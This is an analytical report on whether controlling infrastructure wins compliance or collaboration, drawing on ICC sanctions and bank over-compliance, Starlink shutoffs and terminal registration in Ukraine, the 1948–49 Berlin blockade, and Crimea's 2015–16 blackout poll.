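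Duval appears to be right that the European Commission can add the order by a delegated act, which requires no vote in favour from EU governments or the European Parliament. The Commission used a delegated regulation in 2018 to add new American sanctions on Iran. *Defending Justice* (2025), a legal brief by Al-Haq, one of the Palestinian organisations that the United States later sanctioned, lists that regulation among the statute's amendments. JusticeInfo, however, reported that every EU government would have to agree to add the order.

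The EU's blocking statute might not work. Al-Haq concedes that governments have rarely applied it. Sexton doubts that it would stop over-compliance, because most companies would rather pay a European fine than lose access to the American financial system. Many large European companies left Iran after 2018 even though the statute prohibited them from complying with the American sanctions.

Duval replies that the court is a different kind of customer from Iran. A caterer or electricity supplier in The Hague may have no American business to lose, so a legal duty to keep serving the court might outweigh the fear of American punishment. This seems right for caterers, but a legal duty helps much less with banks and software companies, which have the most to lose and are the hardest to replace.

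The European Commission had still not activated the blocking statute by early December 2026. Its spokesperson said on 14 October that it was not yet ready to do so. In November Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, called the statute a last resort, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026). When reporters asked about the statute on 4 December, Michael McGrath, the justice commissioner, gave no clear answer, but pointed to a recent notice about European companies continuing to serve the court and said diplomacy still had a chance. One of the American licences expires on 7 April 2027, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor*. *The Clock Is Ticking* (Reboul, 2026) urges the Commission to act before then.

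### Did anyone at the court change course?

The court has been defiant in public. After the October listing, Akane promised that it would "continue to fully discharge its mandate". Such statements are weak evidence that the court has resisted the pressure, because it could hardly announce that it had given in.

The vote on Israel's appeal is better evidence of whether sanctions sway judges. By December 2025 the United States had sanctioned six judges and three prosecutors, and their colleagues knew the consequences. Gocha Lordkipanidze of Georgia and Erdenebalsuren Damdin of Mongolia still voted with the majority to reject the appeal, and the United States sanctioned both on 18 December. The later move against the whole court also suggests that pressure on individuals had not achieved what the Trump administration wanted.

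Less visible effects of the sanctions are harder to rule out. Kai Ambos, a German law professor quoted by JusticeInfo, asked why nobody hears anything about the Netanyahu case any more, and suggested that few people want to deal with it. The silence could also be because the court generally cannot try a suspect who is not in custody, and prosecutors do much of their work in secret. Ambos also wondered whether Germany nominated no candidate in the 2026 election of judges to avoid having to protect one from sanctions. That is plausible but a guess, and the German government said it was concentrating on its bid for a seat on the UN Security Council.

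The effect on American staff is better documented. Eric Iverson, an American lawyer in the prosecutor's office, worked on crimes in Darfur, in Sudan. When the United States sanctioned his boss, the prosecutor Karim Khan, Iverson risked punishment at home if he kept doing his job. He sued, then withdrew the case after the Treasury gave him a licence to continue. According to Adam Keith of Human Rights First, which was involved in the lawsuit, such concessions have covered only cases without "protected persons". Americans at the court therefore still risk punishment if they work on Gaza.

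Iverson's case is the clearest example of the sanctions steering work at the court, but it does not show that anyone changed their mind, since he was already working on Darfur. The threat to him also came from his own government, which could fine or imprison him on his return. That government must obey its courts, and a federal judge in New York permanently barred it from applying the sanctions to two American law professors who advised the prosecutor's office, because doing so violated their freedom of speech.

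Outside organisations report more fear. In its *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026), the Coalition for the International Criminal Court warns that groups may stop filing briefs, providing evidence or representing victims because they could be sanctioned next. The coalition also says it has documented over-compliance by European service providers. The letter gives no figures and was written to persuade the Commission to activate the blocking statute. But the court's registrar, Osvaldo Zavala Giler, made a related complaint that companies and NGOs did not know where they stood because of a "lack of clarity" from Brussels, according to Faggionato's *A top ICC official urges the European Commission to act* (2026).

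There is even less evidence about witnesses. The coalition only warns that witness protection is among the services that could suffer if suppliers leave. Witnesses who do not come forward would also be hard to count, like game developers who quietly abandon a project.

Member states have mostly supported the court in words. Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom jointly objected to the October sanctions. Belgium, France, Slovenia and Spain had already called for the blocking statute after the sanctions on individuals. The EU has so far preferred to negotiate. The coalition fears that the talks could end in concessions on the court's jurisdiction or on particular investigations. Such concessions would mean that the sanctions had influenced governments despite failing to influence the judges.

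### The record of sanctions on states

Research on sanctions against countries gives some idea of what to expect. The standard reference is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on both how far the target gave way and how much the sanctions contributed, and counted it as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. The 1990 edition found 40 successes in 115 cases, or about a third. The 2007 edition, written with Barbara Oegg, found much the same rate in 204 episodes. Sanctions that sought modest changes succeeded about half the time, and more ambitious ones succeeded less often.

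In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes and accepted only five. He argued that the use or threat of military force had decided 18 of the others. In eight, he found no evidence that the target had conceded. Six did not meet his definition of economic sanctions, and three were too unclear to classify. His count would put the success rate below 5 percent.

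The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Elliott noted in a 1998 reply to Pape that Pape asked whether sanctions could work in place of force, while Hufbauer and his co-authors asked whether sanctions contributed to a result that other measures also helped bring about. Pape's question is closer to whether control of infrastructure can work without soldiers, and his answer is discouraging because he attributed almost half of the apparent successes to armed force.

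Both counts may still miss cases in which the target conceded before sanctions began. Daniel Drezner argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that targets willing to concede usually do so when threatened, so sanctions are mostly imposed on those unwilling to. In his data on American disputes over trade, labour and the environment, those that ended at the threat stage produced concessions more often than those that reached sanctions. Later datasets have tried to include such cases. One, by Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi (2014), covers more than 1,400 threats and sanctions between 1945 and 2005. Its success rate depends heavily on whether a negotiated settlement counts as success.

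*The Global Sanctions Data Base* (2020), by Gabriel Felbermayr and colleagues, compared the results of sanctions with governments' stated aims. It found that the success rate rose until about 1995 and has fallen since, while financial and travel sanctions became more common. Governments may have begun to use financial sanctions for harder aims, so the decline doesn't show that these sanctions are weaker.

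Drezner's argument applies well to the court. Many of the judges under sanctions had already authorised the Afghanistan investigation, approved the warrants or rejected Israel's appeal, so their defiance is weak evidence of how more cautious people would act. A lawyer who fears losing a bank account can decline to stand for election, and a government can decline to nominate anyone. The licences also keep the sanctions on the court itself partly a threat until April 2027, so it is too early to call them a failure.

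All of these studies measure whether a target gave up something it was doing or planned to do, which this report calls compliance. A success rate of a third would therefore not measure how often people under sanctions begin to inform or work for whoever sanctioned them.

### Whether the banks collaborated

The intermediaries did, for the most part, collaborate. Closing accounts and rejecting transfers enforces the sanctions, and reporting frozen property supplies information, so both count as active help, whatever a bank's managers think of the court. Hohler's European bank is the strongest example, because it enforced a foreign government's policy against its own customer and apparently went further than the law required.

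Motive does not decide whether something is collaboration, so the bank's actions can count as collaboration even though it meant to protect itself, not to help anybody. Software that compares names with a list did much of the work. This automation lets a bank turn a single decision by its compliance department into thousands of refusals, so the American government needs very few willing people. The payment companies' pressure on Steam worked in the same way.

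A stronger objection is that the US government's control of the payment network rests on territorial control of the place where the network is run. Visa and Apple obey because their offices, managers and assets are in the United States, where courts can fine them and police can make arrests. European banks are a better test because American police do not patrol their cities. The banks seem to have acted mainly because they could lose access to dollars, although that threat also comes from a state that controls territory.

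The second half of the claim is weaker than it sounds. The United States wanted Guillou, Prost and Hohler to stop what they were doing, and as far as anyone can tell they did not. It did not ask them to inform on colleagues or help dismantle the court. Their refusal is evidence that cutting off cards and accounts may not win even compliance from senior officials who have salaries, public sympathy and, in Guillou's and Prost's cases, the support of fairly powerful governments. Ambos points out that judges from weaker countries have less protection.

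Helping also demanded little of the banks. They lost a few customers but, unlike the Yemeni banks caught between American sanctions and the Houthis, faced no armed group that objected. The American government asked them only to refuse a service, which a clerk can do from a desk, and not to find the court's witnesses or guard a building.

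## Starlink in Ukraine: a company without an army controls battlefield communications

SpaceX, the American rocket company that Elon Musk runs, can also deny a service remotely, but in Ukraine many of the people who lose it are soldiers in battle. Its Starlink network provides internet access through thousands of satellites in low orbits. A user needs only a clear view of the sky and a terminal about the size of a pizza box. The satellites are close to the ground, so signals arrive with little delay and soldiers can send live video from places with no cable or phone mast.

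The first Starlink terminals reached Ukraine on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion began. By autumn 2025 the country had about 200,000, only half of them from official channels, according to Kuragina's *Tethered to Starlink* (2026). Ukrainian units use them to link command posts, watch drone footage and direct artillery. One artilleryman said that with a live feed from a reconnaissance drone, his unit could open fire within three to five minutes. Without the feed, gunners have to wait for someone to relay coordinates, and they aim less accurately.

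SpaceX has never officially sold Starlink in Russia, but the Russian army obtained terminals through third countries and registered them to front men. Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*, attributes this to the failings of Russia's own systems. Russia has been developing a digital command network for decades that still does not fully work, and its Gonets satellites can send only short text messages. By late 2025 Russian units were attaching Starlink terminals to attack drones, which made the drones hard to jam and let operators steer them by live video.

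SpaceX can switch the service off by area, because its engineers see coverage as hexagonal cells on a map. It can also deactivate individual terminals, disconnect any terminal that moves faster than a set speed, or combine these methods. A speed limit cuts off drones but not soldiers in trenches. In November 2026, UNITED24 Media's *Starshield Speed Limits Hit All Russian-Occupied Ukraine, but Not Kyiv-Controlled Areas* reported a limit of 161 kilometres per hour that applied only in territory Russia held.

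### What Musk did in September 2022

Two disputed episodes date from September 2022. The better known concerns a planned Ukrainian sea drone attack on the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in Crimea, which Russia had annexed in 2014. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk said that he had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. Musk replied that the area had not been active and that "SpaceX did not deactivate anything", according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*. He said he had refused an emergency request to turn coverage on. In remarks quoted by Fortune (2023), he said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war".

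Isaacson corrected his account twice. He first accepted that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed coverage reached Crimea, and that Musk had declined to enable it. The next day he added that he had misdated the policy, because Musk now said it was already in place and he had only reaffirmed it that night, according to Space4Peace's *Elon Musk biographer admits suggestion SpaceX head blocked Ukraine drone attack*. Jalopnik's *Musk Turned Off Starlink In Crimea Before Ukraine Attack On Russia* describes a corrected version in which Musk had disabled coverage near Crimea some time before the attack, whereas Musk says there had never been any. The accounts agree that Ukraine asked for coverage and Musk refused.

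The second episode took place around Kherson, further north, where Ukraine was retaking territory. Daily Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025) reprints a Reuters investigation in which three people familiar with the order said that Musk told staff to cut coverage there on or around 30 September. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Drones watching Russian forces lost their connection, and a Ukrainian military official said that an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav failed as a result. Ukraine later retook both Beryslav and the city of Kherson.

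Musk had written in March 2025 that "we would never do such a thing", and SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying what was wrong with it. The sources are anonymous, but they include people who knew of the order in California and people who lost their connection near the front. The report is probably broadly right, although it leaves the motive and the length of the outage unclear.

In both episodes Musk affected a military operation without needing any Ukrainian to obey him. He needed help only from his own engineers. Reuters reported that the order shocked some employees, but staff carried it out. An employer's ordinary authority seems to have been enough to secure their cooperation.

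Russia's military power may still have influenced the decision. The three people who described the Kherson order believed Musk feared that Russia would respond to Ukrainian advances with nuclear weapons.

### The registration rule of February 2026

On 27 January 2026 a Russian drone, reportedly guided through Starlink, hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people. Within days Ukraine and SpaceX had arranged for terminals moving faster than 90 kilometres per hour to lose their connection. The Ukrainian government then adopted a "whitelist", which the Ministry of Defence announced in *Countering russian drones*. The ministry would collect details of authorised terminals, and SpaceX would disconnect all others in Ukraine.

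Soldiers registered through DELTA, the army's battlefield management system, while civilians and companies used public service centres or the state's online portal. The ministry updated the list once a day, according to Ukrinform's *Verified Starlink terminals operational as Russian access blocked*. By 5 February the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, had announced that Russian terminals no longer worked.

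Unregistered terminals stopped working regardless of who owned them, so Ukrainians had to identify themselves to keep a service they already had. They were only complying, and many of them were soldiers in the army that wanted the list of registered users.

Russian units lost their live video first. The Insider's *No connection* describes command posts without drone feeds and troops returning to radios and wired field telephones. Rubikon, a Russian drone unit that had regularly published videos of strikes far behind Ukrainian lines, published none in the first weeks of February.

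The effect on the fighting is harder to measure. Ukraine's general staff counted 338 clashes on 1 February and no more than 200 on any of the next seven days, but the daily average for January and February was about 180, so 1 February was unusual. Ukrainian forces also advanced in the south-east, and The Insider gives estimates of 49 and more than 200 square kilometres for the first week. But Ukraine had moved large reinforcements to the area. On 10 February, Russia's internet regulator also began slowing Telegram, the messaging app that many Russian units used to share coordinates. ISW, an American research institute that tracks the war, thinks the loss of Starlink and the slowing of Telegram made each other's effects worse. Estonia's military intelligence chief, quoted by Trench Art, said Russian command had been disrupted but had not collapsed.

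Russian troops improvised quickly, but with worse equipment. They laid fibre-optic cable and relayed signals through chains of Wi-Fi antennas, which Ukrainian drones attacked. Volunteers raised money for Yamal, a Russian satellite service. Its large dishes revealed soldiers' positions, and its signal could fail in wind or rain. Fifty gigabytes, shared by everyone using the dish, cost 6,000 roubles.

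*1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia's War Effort?* (Kitachayev, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian analyst who expected Russia to need at least three months to deploy a technical solution at scale. Other Ukrainian estimates were as long as six months. In October, Russia was still trying to get Starlink terminals registered, which suggests its replacements fell short.

### Ukrainians who registered terminals for Russia

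The rule created a new way to help the Russian army, because a Russian unit might get back online if somebody in Ukraine registered its terminal under a real identity. Recruiters began looking for people to do this almost at once. The SSU, Ukraine's security service, detained an unemployed couple in Izmail, in the Odesa region. Russians had allegedly found them through Telegram channels advertising "easy money" and offered them $30 per terminal. Euromaidan Press' *Russian military promises $240 to Ukrainians who register Starlink terminals* lists other offers of up to 10,000 hryvnias, or about $240.

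Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s security service breaks up two schemes registering Starlink terminals for Russia* (2026) describes recruits who registered one terminal in their own name and then came under pressure to bring in others. The SSU said several were unemployed or dependent on drugs. In July the SSU accused a man in Dnipro of using other people's personal data to get more than 1,000 terminals verified at post offices. In October it detained an 18-year-old who had registered 15 in the names of relatives and acquaintances and prepared false details for 133 more, as 24 Канал's *Хотів активувати 148 терміналів* reported.

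Some people did not know they were helping Russia. A loader in Odesa enlisted at least 12 acquaintances under false pretences, according to the SSU, and some recruiters posed as Ukrainian soldiers who could not register a terminal they had bought. Help obtained through deception is poor evidence that Ukrainians were willing to help Russia.

Most of this evidence comes from the SSU, which has reasons to publicise arrests, and its accusations are not convictions. But a Russian drone channel also said it knew of 200 successful registrations through paid Ukrainians. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian troops in Ukraine tricked into revealing battlefield locations* (2026) reports that a group of Ukrainian hackers set up a fake registration service for Russian troops, and 31 Ukrainians contacted it offering to help. Russia almost certainly paid Ukrainians to register terminals. It is much less clear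 how many of the terminals worked, or for how long, because the SSU says it blocked those it found.

The evidence of threats is thinner. Ukraine's agency for prisoners of war said it had documented cases of Russians threatening captured soldiers' families to make them register terminals. The Record's *Starlink restrictions hit Russian forces as Moscow seeks workarounds* notes that nobody could independently verify this. A human rights lawyer interviewed in *Occupiers are blackmailing the families of prisoners of war* (Skachko, 2026) warned that relatives who gave in would still go to prison. If the agency is right, these families faced threats from both sides, much like villagers in contested territory.

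Those who knowingly registered terminals collaborated, since they lent their names and ran errands for the Russian army. Russia won their help after it had lost the service, whereas SpaceX, which operated the network, and the Ukrainian government, which wrote the rule, did not. Controlling a network may therefore create collaborators for an opponent, because those shut out have a reason to buy access from those let in.

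Russia had no troops in Izmail or Dnipro, so it got this help without territorial control. This only slightly weakens Kalyvas's argument, since the Vietcong also had secret helpers in government-held hamlets. Russia also could not protect its recruits, and registration gave the Ukrainian police a record of who they were. Any threats to prisoners' families did depend on armed force, because Russia was holding the prisoners.

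Ukraine also gained information from the cut-off by deceiving Russian soldiers. The hackers said that soldiers hoping to be reconnected had sent them $5,870 and data on 2,420 terminals, including the terminals' locations. The Record could not verify the figures, but The Insider reports that Ukraine's defence ministry confirmed the operation. Dependence on Starlink apparently led soldiers in places where Ukraine had no garrison to give their positions to strangers.

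### Ukraine's dependence and Washington's control

Ukraine came to rely more heavily on Starlink after 2022. A supplier told Ukrainian media in October 2026 that tens of thousands of new terminals were arriving every month. President Volodymyr Zelensky was still publicly thanking Musk in 2025, and his office did not answer Reuters' questions about Kherson. Both might reflect deference, but Ukraine also had good reason to be grateful, and in 2026 it was SpaceX that carried out a Ukrainian request.

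The American government seems to have made the clearest use of Ukraine's dependence as leverage. In February 2023 SpaceX said it was restricting the use of commercial Starlink to control attack drones. It offers governments a separate military service, Starshield, mostly under Pentagon contracts. On 14 October 2026, during a dispute between the Trump administration and Zelensky, Ukrainian drones using Starshield began to lose their connection above 160 kilometres per hour. The next day the threshold fell to between 60 and 80 before rising again. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) notes that sources cited by Western media blamed the administration.

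On the first day, recorded hits on Russian equipment were 71 percent below the previous month's average, according to figures Kuragina cites from Oko Gora, a group that analyses public information. One Ukrainian commander said his unit lost more than $1 million worth of drones that night. The limits ended on 24 October, but on 12 November Zelensky said they were back and preventing Ukrainian interceptors from catching Russian jet-powered drones. Ukraine asked the United States for an explanation, according to Meduza's *Zelensky says Starshield again being restricted at the front* (2026).

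Ukrainian units responded to the first limits by testing what speeds still worked and changing their tactics. This suggests that even a very dependent army may try to work around a restriction before it gives in. The lifting of those limits does not show that Ukraine had conceded anything.

Replacing Starlink would take years. Its closest competitor, Eutelsat's OneWeb, has roughly 600 satellites, according to *‘Don’t believe in fairy tales’*, an article on Russia's search for a signal. Kuragina thinks Ukraine's most realistic option is to combine several communication channels with drones that can fly more of their mission on their own.

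Russia is building a rival network called Rassvet and plans to spend over 100 billion roubles (about €1 billion) on it by 2030, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia launches first batch of satellites in bid to create Starlink rival* (2026). It launched the first 16 satellites in March 2026. By August they gave Russia at least two periods of coverage over Ukraine each day, each lasting more than an hour, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia's Starlink rival Rassvet is operational over Ukraine* (2026). A few hours of service a day is enough to send orders but not to guide drones around the clock. Flynn's *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine* (2026) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence said in November that Russia was already using Rassvet for military communications. Euromaidan Press' *Faster than originally planned* reports that Russia had 32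 satellites in orbit and wanted 292 by 2027.

The prospect of losing customers may restrain SpaceX. According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, Musk hinted in 2025 that he might disable Starlink in Ukraine, then denied any such plan once Ukraine and its allies began looking for alternatives.

The United States has much stronger means of restraining SpaceX. It had about $22 billion in contracts with the company in 2025, and SpaceX needs American licences for its launches and radio frequencies. But the government also depends on SpaceX. When President Trump threatened Musk's contracts that year, Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts, though he soon withdrew the threat. Lori Garver, a former deputy head of NASA, responded that the government needed "contractual assurances" against a cut-off. A court could enforce such assurances, but probably not fast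 enough in a case like Beryslav, where hours mattered.

Russia had no contract to cancel or licence to withdraw. Its diplomats argued at the United Nations that SpaceX might be breaking international space law, and its recruiters kept looking for Ukrainians with identity papers.

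## West Berlin in 1948–49 and Crimea in 2015–16: cutting supplies to people under another side's rule

Unlike SpaceX in Ukraine, the Soviet Union had an army next to the people it cut off. In June 1948 it stopped most supplies to the western sectors of Berlin, where about 2.2 million people lived. Soviet officials controlled the roads, the railways and much of the electricity supply. But American, British and French garrisons held the sectors themselves, and attacking them could have started a war with the only country that had atomic bombs. Similarly, at the end of 2015 Crimea drew most of its electricity from Ukraine, but Russian forces held the peninsula.

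Both were general cut-offs, but people in both places had other ways to get food or power. Holding out therefore does not show that they supported their rulers.

### Two currencies and a blockade

After the Second World War the victors divided Germany into four zones. They also divided Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone, into four sectors. The Soviets insisted that each power supply its own sector, so the western powers had to bring in food and coal from their own zones.

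The immediate quarrel was about money. On 20 June 1948 the western powers introduced the Deutsche Mark in their zones, but not in Berlin, as a step towards a separate West German state. Two days later the Soviets announced a new currency for their own zone and the whole of Berlin. Daniel Harrington's *The Air Force Can Deliver Anything*, a US Air Force history, explains that the American and British military governors thought accepting the Soviet currency would put the city under Soviet control. On 23 June they brought a version of the Deutsche Mark, stamped with a "B", into their sectors. Berlin now had two currencies, and the Soviets wanted to keep the western one out of their zone.

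Electricity from the Soviet sector stopped just before midnight that day, according to the University of Birmingham's *Cold War History*. At 2 a.m. Soviet officials closed the railway from the west, blaming "technical difficulties", and suspended road and barge traffic. By morning they had also banned sales of food and other supplies from their zone to the western sectors. RAF100 Schools' *Britain and the Berlin Airlift 1948–49* estimates that West Berlin had reserves for two to three weeks, while George Mason University's *Berlin Airlift* gives an estimate of 35 days of food and 45 days of coal.

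Historians disagree about what Stalin wanted, partly because the Moscow archives that might settle the question are closed. Harrington argues that the original plan was to hold Berlin hostage to make the western powers abandon their plans for West Germany. Stalin also told German communist leaders in March 1948 that "maybe we'll drive them out" of the city, and he may have expected frightened Berliners to turn on the western garrisons. If Harrington is right, the blockade was aimed mainly at the governments in Washington, London and Paris, and winning over Berliners would have been a secondary benefit.

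### Who registered for Soviet rations

Early in the blockade, the Soviets offered food and fuel to any West Berliner who registered for a ration card in the east. Everyone had lost supplies, but each person could now recover some by doing what the Soviets asked. The general cut-off therefore created some of the incentive to comply that a selective one would. Berlin is also unusually informative because registrations could be counted, while people in a blackout rarely have a choice that can be measured this way.

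Few West Berliners took up the offer. Origins' *The Berlin Airlift* reports that 21,000 people, less than 1 percent of the population, applied in the first two weeks. The number peaked at 103,000, about 5 percent, in March 1949. *Coal, calories and candy bombers* (2018), a British government history post, gives a total of only 20,000, but this probably leaves out the winter because it is so close to the early count. Ricardo Neuner's essay in *Blockaded Victors*, a collection by Müller-Toovey, Hansen and colleagues, also puts the winter figure at about 100,000.

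People had several reasons to refuse. According to Origins, many at first doubted that the Soviets could deliver what they promised. Others could get enough through gaps in the blockade, and some refused on principle or because the airlift had won them over. Registering also meant giving a name and address to officials whom many Berliners had reason to distrust, since Red Army soldiers had looted and raped in the city in 1945. The counts don't show how many people refused for each reason.

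Five percent would still have been a lot of people if they had become active helpers. Kalyvas cites an average only slightly higher for the strong supporters of both sides in seven insurgencies. But collecting a ration is compliance at most, and these accounts give no sign that the Soviets asked the cardholders to inform on anyone or do any work. Some may have had jobs in the east and found it convenient to shop there.

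The city election of 5 December 1948 gives some evidence about the other 95 percent. Moscow had decided in November to cancel the vote in its sector. The SED, the communist-led party that ran the east, refused to stand in the west because it considered the election illegitimate. The Social Democrats won 64.5 percent, up 15.8 points from 1946, and two other non-communist parties shared the rest.

That increase overstates how far opinion moved. The 1946 election had covered the whole city, including the Soviet sector, and the SED had taken part. Before the blockade began, the party's leaders already expected to lose the next election, and one of them, Wilhelm Pieck, told Stalin so in March 1948. The vote is therefore good evidence that the blockade failed to win West Berliners over, but weaker evidence that it turned them against the Soviets, since most of them seem to have opposed the Soviets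 already.

### A leaky blockade

Several historians have challenged the best-known account of the blockade, in which the Soviets tried to starve West Berlin and western planes saved it. Paul Steege argues that the blockade was never total, and William Stivers made the same point in his 1997 article, *The Incomplete Blockade*. Neuner's essay describes how West Berliners got food from the surrounding countryside and the Soviet sector.

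West Berliners got some of their food through "hoarding trips", which Berliners had learned to make in the hungry years after the war. They took a train to the end of the line in the Soviet zone, sometimes cycled on to a village, and came back with whatever they could buy. East German transport police counted 420,000 such trips in the first weeks of October 1948 and seized 7,000 tons of food. Even so, West Berliners smuggled in an estimated 73,000 tons between July and October.

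That comes to nearly 600 tons a day. American planners had calculated that West Berlin needed at least 1,439 tons of food a day, so the smuggled food equaled about two-fifths of the minimum by weight. It probably provided a smaller share of the calories, because almost two-thirds of it was potatoes and other vegetables, while the airlift carried dehydrated food when it could.

The border inside the city was even more open. About 200,000 people crossed between sectors each day, and many carried goods home. The police checked only goods traffic until October, when they began to stop private vehicles too. They did not put up effective road barriers until February 1949, and people could cross on foot or by bicycle throughout. State-run shops and restaurants had reopened in the east, where West Berliners could buy food more cheaply than on the black market because their Deutsche Marks were worth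 more than the eastern currency.

Many West Berliners who refused a Soviet ration card were eating eastern potatoes, so refusing did not mean choosing to go hungry. This greatly weakens the idea that they endured starvation out of loyalty to the West. Still, hoarding trips were tiring and the police might take everything, whereas a card was a legal way to get food. So many people preferred the trips that they probably disliked registering with the Soviets, whether from loyalty, distrust or fear of what their neighbours would think.

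The leaks also show how hard it is to cut off a place that one's own economy depends on. Businesses in the Soviet sector relied on suppliers and services in the west, so complete closure would have hurt both sides. The western powers responded with a counter-blockade. Origins gives some importance to the Soviets' need for western goods, but Neuner thinks the counter-blockade had little effect because it worked only within Berlin.

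### The airlift as a substitute

The western powers could not force open the railways without risking war, but a 1945 agreement gave them three air corridors. The first flights for the city's civilians began within days. According to HistoryNet, West Berlin normally used 13,500 tons of supplies a day, and the planners' minimum was 3,439 tons, of which 2,000 were coal and the rest food. Neuner puts the requirement at 5,000 tons and says the planes brought in only about 3,000 a day in July. From January 1949 they delivered between 5,500 and 8,000 a day. On the record day, 16 April, a plane landed every 62 seconds and the total reached 12,941 tons, still less than the city had used on an ordinary day before the blockade.

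Planners had to save weight. Harrington notes that they sent flour, yeast and coal because these weighed less than the bread Berliners would bake with them. They also sent real coffee instead of the usual substitute, because making the substitute used fuel.

The airlift therefore supplied enough to live on, but very little comfort. According to *Coal, calories and candy bombers*, electricity was available only between 11 p.m. and 1 a.m., so anyone who wanted to cook or iron with it had to stay up. Berliners cut down trees for firewood, and Neuner credits a mild winter with helping to prevent a humanitarian crisis. Two winters earlier, when there was no blockade, 390 people in Berlin had frozen to death.

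Registrations for Soviet ration cards kept rising until March 1949, when the airlift was already meeting the basic need for food. A shortage of fuel may help to explain this, because the cards covered fuel as well as food. If so, the rise is slight evidence that a longer or colder winter might have led more people to register.

### What the garrisons protected

West Berliners could refuse the Soviet offer without much fear of punishment because Soviet police did not patrol their streets. In Kalyvas's terms, the western garrisons shielded them. Nobody could arrest someone at home in the American sector for not having a card, but the protection did not extend far outside the western sectors, as people on hoarding trips discovered.

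The garrisons could not have defeated the Soviet forces around them, but they could protect people because an attack on them would have been an attack on the United States, Britain and France. The week the airlift began, President Truman sent bombers to Britain of a type that could carry nuclear weapons. Harrington points out that the Soviets would have had to shoot first to stop the airlift, whereas they could keep the railways shut without doing anything more.

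The Soviets ran the station Radio Berlin, but its mast stood in the French sector, on ground they did not hold. The mast was close to the new airfield at Tegel and endangered planes landing in fog. The French commandant, Jean Ganeval, asked the Soviets to remove it, and they refused. On 16 December 1948 his military police surrounded the site and his engineers blew up the mast. The Russian technicians tried to telephone for help, but someone had cut the lines.

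The Soviets had insisted on dividing Berlin into sectors. Harrington points out that the western powers had proposed ruling the whole city jointly, which would have let Soviet officials interfere with the arrival and distribution of supplies. The airlift might then have failed.

Berliners also actively helped the garrisons, which counts as collaboration. German workers loaded and unloaded the planes, and up to 17,000 people, more than half of them women, helped build Tegel in about three months, sorting rubble from wartime bombing for the runway. Wages may have mattered as much as loyalty, because the blockade had left many factories short of power and materials. But Berliners helped the side that held the ground, as Kalyvas's theory predicts, even though the other side controlled more of the city's normal supplies.

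His theory also says that people watch for signs of who will stay, and the evidence for this is mixed. At the start of the blockade, one Berliner quoted by George Mason University said that everybody believed the Americans would give up the city. Truman's advisers favoured leaving, although he told them on 28 June, "We are staying. Period." People who expected the Soviets to win had good reason to register early, yet hardly anyone did. Perhaps the Berliner exaggerated the mood, or perhaps people saw no need to decide while they still had food. Jörg Morré, in Müller-Toovey and colleagues' collection, argues that West Berliners became more attached to the western powers as the airlift grew. By then, planes were flying over every few minutes, which was a fairly convincing sign that the garrisons meant to stay.

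The Soviets lifted the blockade on 12 May 1949. The western powers, whose governments it was aimed at, went ahead with the West German state, so the blockade had also failed to make them comply.

### Crimea's blackout and the New Year poll

There is much less evidence from Crimea about what people were willing to do. After the Russian annexation, Ukraine still supplied about 70 percent of the peninsula's electricity, according to *Russia Plans Survey in Crimea on Ukraine Electricity Contract* (2016). In November 2015, saboteurs on the Ukrainian mainland blew up the pylons carrying power lines to Crimea, and most of the peninsula lost power. Ukraine later restored part of the supply, but its contract with Russia expired at the end of December.

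Ukraine was willing to sign a new electricity contract on one condition. Alexander Novak, Russia's energy minister, said Ukraine wanted the text to read "Electricity is supplied to Crimea on the territory of Ukraine", as Bos (2016) reported for Vatican Radio. Novak took the demand to President Putin, who ordered a poll of Crimeans.

VTsIOM, a state-run pollster, questioned 2,525 people in Crimea and 500 in Sevastopol on 31 December and 1 January. About 93 percent opposed the contract, 6 percent supported it, and 94 percent said they were ready for temporary difficulties without it, according to Kyiv Post's *Kremlin spokesman says Russia unlikely to sign Ukrainian version of contract* (2016).

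Those numbers deserve little weight. In *In Putin's new dodgy 'referendum' Crimeans asked to reject Ukrainian electricity* (Coynash, 2016), the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group objected that VTsIOM had carried out, processed and reported the survey within 24 hours of Putin's order. The survey was also done by telephone, as TASS's *93.1% of Crimea residents oppose electricity supplies on Ukraine's conditions* confirms. A caller who worked for the state and had people's phone numbers asked them whether Crimea belonged to Ukraine. Saying yes could be dangerous, so people had reason to say no whatever they believed.

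The wording of the two questions, quoted in Johnson's Russia List's *What Do Russians Really Think?*, made the answer even easier. The first asked about a contract that "describes Crimea as part of Ukraine", so anyone who wanted the electricity had to accept that description too. The second asked whether people would put up with "minor disruptions" over the next three or four months. Respondents did not have to say whether they would accept long, indefinite blackouts.

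Denis Volkov, a sociologist at the independent Levada Center, objected less to the survey's findings than to its use as a public relations exercise whose result everyone knew beforehand, according to Goble (2016), *Putin's Real Abuse of Polling Not in Reported Results, Volkov Says*. Volkov may well be right that most Crimeans would have rejected the contract anyway. Another telephone poll, of 800 people, found that 82 percent supported the annexation, according to UNIAN's *Poll*, though fear could have influenced those answers too.

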